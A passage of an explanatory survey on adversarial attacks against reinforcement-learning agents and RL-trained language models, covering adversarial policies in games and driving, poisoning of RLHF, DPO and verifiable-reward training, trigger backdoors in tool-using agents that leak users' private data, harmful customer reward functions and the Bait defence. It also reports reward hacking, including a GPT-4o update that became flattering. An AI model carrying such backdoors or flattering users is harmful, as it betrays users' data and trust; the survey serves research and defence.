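The idea also worked in experiments. In Kuhn poker, a game small enough to compute exploitability exactly, victims trained against a full best response had the lowest exploitability. In robot sumo, where the policies were neural networks, victims trained with a faster attacker resisted new attackers better than victims from ordinary adversarial training or self-play, though the attacks in this setting give only a lower bound on exploitability.

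### A corrupted teammate

A supposed teammate of the victim can also mix normal and hostile behaviour. If an attacker takes over one member of a cooperating team, the others keep their trained policies while the attacker looks for the behaviour that lowers the team's return the most. In Simin Li and colleagues' version of this attack, Adversarial Minority Influence, the corrupted member learns to draw the others into behaviour that the attacker has chosen.

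Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that such an experiment may not show any influence, because the team has also lost a useful member. In their tests, making one team member act at random could greatly increase the failure rate.

A fair test would measure both effects. For example, a team of four might win 90% of its games normally, 55% when one member acts at random and 20% when an attacker controls that member. The first 35-point drop comes from losing a teammate, and the second comes from the attacker's skill. Spare capacity would help with the first drop, while the second requires the other members to stop reacting to the teammate the attacker controls.

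### Neutral bystanders

Peng and colleagues trained attackers that are neither opponents nor teammates of the victims. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the attackers were neutral units that took no part in the battle between the victim's side and the computer's. In a driving simulator, they were other cars. The attackers could not see the victims' rewards, so they learned from visible signs of trouble, such as damage to the victims and delays in their task. A recurrent network estimated these rewards from the part of the scene the attackers could see. The table gives the victims' success rates.

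| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed army of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving, three victims | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing a junction, one victim | 72% | 28% |

Both driving tasks had three attacking cars, and on the motorway there were only two other cars apart from the victims. With so many attackers, some failures may be due to obstruction alone. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser partly for this reason. In driving, even a perfect policy depends on other drivers cooperating, so a low success rate under attack doesn't prove that the victim drove badly. Showing that the attackers misled the victims would require comparing them with cars that were merely in the way, or estimating how well the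 best possible driver would have done.

Retraining had the same drawback as with the humanoids, but more severely. Training the victims in one of the battles against three fixed attackers raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to 35% without an attack. PATROL, a defence that treats training as a game between attacker and defender, did better in the contest between single marines, where the victim won 82% of the time under attack. The victim's win rate fell to 38% when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained the attackers.

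### Attack rewards written by a language model

Most of these attackers learn from a single signal at the end of an episode, so they get little information about how to improve. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) adds a bonus for reaching new states or for departing from earlier behaviour. The resulting attacker won 83.9% of games in You Shall Not Pass by intercepting the runner instead of lying on the ground.

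Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to write the attacker's reward function, but not to play the game. In each of four rounds, the model received a description of the game and proposed four reward functions. The researchers briefly trained an attacker with each, and the model used the training records to pick the best one, on which it based the next four. The reward for sumo, for example, combined points for keeping upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent.

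The full method, ARCS, also looks for *critical states*, in which a bad action by the victim does the most damage, and rewards the attacker for disturbing the victim there. In You Shall Not Pass, forcing the victim to act at random in these states raised its failure rate from 52% to 79%, but only to 57% when the same number of states were chosen at random. The table compares the attackers' success rates. The second method, by Guo and colleagues, uses a fixed formula that raises the attacker's reward and lowers the victim's.

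| Game | Gleave and colleagues' method | Fixed two-part formula | Reward by language model | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a motorway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Cutting in from a slip road | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

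The written rewards helped most in the driving tasks, where they beat the fixed formula by 10 to 18 percentage points, compared with 6 to 9 in the humanoid games. ARCS needs no access to the victim's network, but it assumes the attacker can see everything the victim observes, which is hard to arrange on a real road.

Progress in You Shall Not Pass is less clear than the table suggests. Gleave and colleagues reported 86% with their original method in 2019, about the same as ARCS, but Jiang and colleagues got only 51% when they ran that method. The 86% was for the best of five attackers, which may explain part of the difference.

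## The same attack goals against language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often finish with reinforcement learning. In that last stage the model is a policy, and most parts of the decision process have a counterpart in language model training.

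| Part | Chatbot | Agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The instruction and the history of actions and results |
| Action | The next token, or the whole answer | A tool call, such as opening a web page |
| Transition | The token joins the text | The website or program responds |
| Reward | A score from a learned reward model or an automatic checker | Usually whether the task was completed |

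The mapping is weakest for transitions. A chatbot's next state is the old text plus one token, and the chatbot usually receives one reward for the whole answer. If the answer counts as a single action, the task is close to a contextual bandit, and an attacker gains little from timing or planning. Tool-using agents are closer to the agents in earlier sections, because a website can respond in ways the agent didn't expect.

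Perturbation budgets don't carry over well to language models either. An attacker can change every pixel in an image by 0.001, but words can't be changed by such small amounts, and changing a word may also change what the user is asking for. An attacker can alter a robot's camera image without altering the real scene, but a chatbot's prompt is itself the situation the chatbot has to respond to.

Rewards are also less direct, because people usually say which of two answers they prefer instead of giving a number. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such feedback affects the learned policy less predictably than numerical rewards do, and that an attacker who can only flip preference labels in a fixed dataset has less freedom than one who can set rewards or transitions.

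### How false preferences reach the policy

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model r learns from people's comparisons, using the same formula as RAT, the preference-based steering attack. The language model π then learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and π₀ the model before this stage. The second term keeps π close to π₀. In the ideal solution, an answer that scores Δr more than another has its odds against that answer multiplied by exp(Δr/β).

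Suppose false labels make the reward model score a harmful answer 2 points above a refusal when a trigger is present, and β = 0.5. The odds of the harmful answer rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the answer's probability under π₀ was 0.1%, it rises to about 5%. If earlier poisoning had raised that probability to 10%, it rises to 86%. With clean labels that put the refusal 2 points ahead, the same 10% falls to 0.2%. In practice a rare answer is even harder to reinforce, because the model learns only from answers it generates.

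*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) was the first paper to study this route, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025). The attacker is one of the people who rate answers, and prefers harmful ones whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger word. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut a reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 43%, without reducing its accuracy on other prompts. But the final language model began to respond to the trigger only when about 5% of the comparisons were altered. An attack limited to one harmful topic needed 3%.

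The gap arises partly because the attacker can mislabel answers for the reward model but can't choose which answers the language model generates later. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They also assume that nobody checks the labels and that both stages use the same prompts.

### Attacks on several stages of training

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning examples, the preferences, or both. They compared RLHF, using the PPO algorithm, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preferences without a separate reward model. The table gives results for a small model trained with DPO.

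| Fine-tuning examples poisoned | DPO comparisons poisoned | Harmful answers with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The fine-tuning percentages refer to 4,500 examples of refusals, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. Poisoning 2% of them produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, until clean preference training suppressed it. With PPO, a poisoned reward model had almost no effect on its own, even with 5% of comparisons altered. Poisoning both the reward model and the fine-tuning data succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest. The example with β shows one way this could happen, since false rewards have more effect on an answer that is already fairly likely.

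This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier 5% threshold. Rando and Tramèr also included poisoned data in fine-tuning, for simplicity, but report that their attack works without it. The two teams used different models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their three-stage experiment limits that claim, because after poisoned fine-tuning and then clean DPO, a poisoned PPO stage could not revive the backdoor.

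Other attackers want a particular behaviour that isn't obviously dangerous. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that made a model write unusually long answers in response to a trigger word. *SAFER* (2025) lists several methods for filtering out suspicious comparisons, but it also reports that one attack succeeded by flipping just 0.3% of labels and got past conventional defences.

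### Rewards from automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, so the developer needs no reward model. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each problem and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is 0, so the answers provide no training signal.

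Sanderson and colleagues regard GRPO as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it doesn't use preference labels supplied by people, but an attacker can still poison the training problems. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this by adding 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, without changing the checker. The prompts combined a checkable problem with a harmful request so that the model was more likely to earn the reward by complying with the request than by refusing.

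Across five models and three subjects, the trigger led to harmful answers 60.5–76.3% of the time, compared with 9.0–24.6% before training. Models trained only on clean data gave harmful answers 10.7–25.8% of the time. The average rise over the original models is about 55 percentage points, less than the 73% in the paper's summary. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved much like those trained on clean data and solved about as many problems.

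An automatic checker therefore protects against false labels but not against prompts for which harmful behaviour earns reward. Attackers can also exploit training that is shared between several computers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a form of GRPO in which participants exchange the answers they generate, so a malicious participant can supply answers for the others to learn from.

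### Backdoors in agents that use tools

Two studies from October 2025 planted backdoors in tool-using agents through supervised fine-tuning rather than false rewards. They therefore test how well a corrupted policy keeps its backdoor more than they test reward poisoning.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to send a user's private information to an attacker when a trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output. They used τ-Bench, which simulates customer service, and WebArena, which simulates websites. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model leaked information after training on directly poisoned examples.

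| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| τ-Bench | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

Because of the jump between 80 and 100 examples, a test at a slightly lower poisoning rate could make the same attack look harmless. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

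The attacker doesn't need access to the dataset. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model browse websites and use its recorded actions to train a cheaper agent. An attacker who controls one of those sites can plant instructions that the teacher obeys, and the bad actions enter the training data. Poisoning rates of 5% in τ-Bench and 2.3% in WebArena gave success rates of 100% and 91.7%. The planted instructions worked on the untrained agents 17% and 41% of the time, so poisoning doesn't account for all of this success.

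Boisvert and colleagues then took a τ-Bench agent trained with a 5% poisoning rate and trained it further with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The clean tasks never contained the trigger, so the agent wasn't prompted to leak data and couldn't be penalised for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent would have received the same reward for completing the task whether or not it leaked data along the way.

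This also helps explain why clean preference training suppressed the backdoors of Sanderson and colleagues. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and the clean comparisons trained it to refuse such requests in general. Whether further training removes a backdoor seems to depend more on whether it penalises the hidden behaviour than on how much training there is.

Screening the data did not reliably help. The best of four guardrail models caught 69.3% of the examples from poisoned websites without false alarms, but it missed more than 225, the number that had been enough for the direct attack to have some effect. A detector that examines changes in the network's weights caught every attack on a backdoored base model, but it also flagged 97–100% of harmless tasks.

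*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that needs several triggers in the right order. The first appears in the user's request and the others in what the agent sees as it works. The attacker controls all of the agent's training and provides the finished agent. In a simulated shop, the agents took the attacker's actions 97–100% of the time on average across four text models when the full sequence appeared, and almost never when part of it was missing.

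The study also shows how a failure can arise without any attack. One of the original agents completed 80% of its shopping tasks, but none when its first observation was blank. The version with the backdoor still completed 78% with a blank first observation, probably because its training included interrupted sequences. A developer who tested only for robustness would have preferred the compromised agent. However, two general-purpose models did better after clean fine-tuning than with the backdoor.

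### Customers who supply the reward

Some companies let customers train a model with their own prompts and reward function, while the provider generates the answers and updates the weights. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who rewards harmful answers to obtain a model that no longer refuses. Unlike most poisoning attackers, this customer needs no trigger or secret access, because the service is designed to accept their rewards.

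They tested the attack on Tinker, a commercial training service, for as little as $20. On three benchmarks, the attack raised a 20-billion-parameter model's average harmfulness score from 1.9 to 66.6. *Token Buncher* (2025) also cites preliminary experiments in which attackers who used reinforcement learning easily bypassed defences that assume supervised fine-tuning.

The proposed defence, Bait, tests the customer's reward function during training. The provider secretly replaces some of the model's answers with openly harmful ones from a separate "bait" model, then computes

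δ = mean reward of the bait answers − mean reward of the model's own answers.

If δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of the rewards, so the model learns to avoid what the customer rewarded. For example, if the bait answers receive rewards of 8 and 9 and the model's own answers receive 0, 0, 1 and 3, δ is 7.5 and the provider reverses the rewards. The model never trains on the bait answers.

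The provider could wrongly penalise an honest customer whose task is still too hard for the model. If every answer earns 0, δ is 0 and the defence reverses the rewards. This reversal occurred in up to 75% of harmless cases early in training, but it did little damage because equal rewards give GRPO no learning signal.

Huang and colleagues evaluated the defence on their own test system, because Tinker doesn't let customers change how it generates answers or updates the model. The attacker mixed harmful prompts with one of three legitimate tasks.

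| Legitimate task | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints, a number game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld, household tasks | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

In the number game, the defended model was about as harmless as it had been before training, when it scored 6.75. Protection varied more in the other two tasks, with standard deviations of 11.5 and 14.0 across three runs. Bait increased training time by 3.8% and memory use by 46.7%.

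An attacker who knows about the defence can try to spot the bait answers and give them low scores. This raised the share of harmful groups that Bait missed from about 5% to 30%. But the attacker also gave low scores to some of the model's own harmful answers, which interfered with the attack. The harmfulness score stayed near 6 at the default setting, but rose to 13.7 when the provider used only one bait answer in each group of 24.

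The experiments cover one such attacker and models of only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The same judge model supplied the attacker's rewards and measured the harm, so some of the measured harm may reflect answers that suited that judge.

### Attacks and reward hacking

Huang and colleagues' threat model also includes customers who supply a harmful reward function by mistake. This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw that nobody planted. Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns the wrong goal from a training reward that may be correct.

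In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Users may at first like a flattering answer that serves them badly later, so a model that learns from their immediate reactions can learn to flatter even if nobody manipulates the feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which cites OpenAI's account, studies deliberate manipulation, in which someone uses feedback to insert false knowledge into a model for all of its users.

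An attack can produce the same reward model as a flaw in honest ratings. If 60% of honest raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer about 0.41 higher (ln(0.6/0.4)). If honest raters are evenly split but an attacker supplies 20% of the ratings and always chooses flattery, the flattering answer again gets 60% of the ratings and the model learns the same difference. Removing the attacker's ratings fixes the second model, but fixing the first requires a better measure of what a good answer is.

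So the behaviour alone may not reveal the cause. An investigator would have to find out who supplied the data and whether the behaviour disappears without it. A hidden trigger is stronger evidence of an attack, since ordinary reward hacking should also show up in normal use.

### Tested findings and analogies

Researchers have tested some of the findings from games and robots on language models, though often with a different method of attack.

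| Finding from games and robots | Status for language models |
|---|---|
| False rewards can corrupt a policy | Tested with preference labels, poisoned prompts and customers' reward functions |
| A few poisoned records can plant a backdoor | Tested in chatbots and tool-using agents |
| Attacks transfer between models | Tested with prompts that bypass safety training, according to Rando and Tramèr |
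| Training against an adversary improves robustness | Partly tested |
| Proven thresholds protect a learner from small false rewards | Analogy; the proofs assume a table of Q-values |
| Small, planned changes to observations cause large losses | Analogy; text has no close equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel |
| Strange but legal play defeats a superhuman agent | Analogy; a conversation has no fixed rules or agreed winner |

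The evidence on adversarial training comes from *CHASE* (2026), which trains a language model against rewritten harmful requests. The model refused none of these requests before reinforcement learning with GRPO and 48% afterwards. Its refusals were still inconsistent, so a second stage fine-tuned it on the best of them, along with an equal number of harmless examples to keep it helpful. As with the Go programs, an attacker who trains against the finished model might still succeed.
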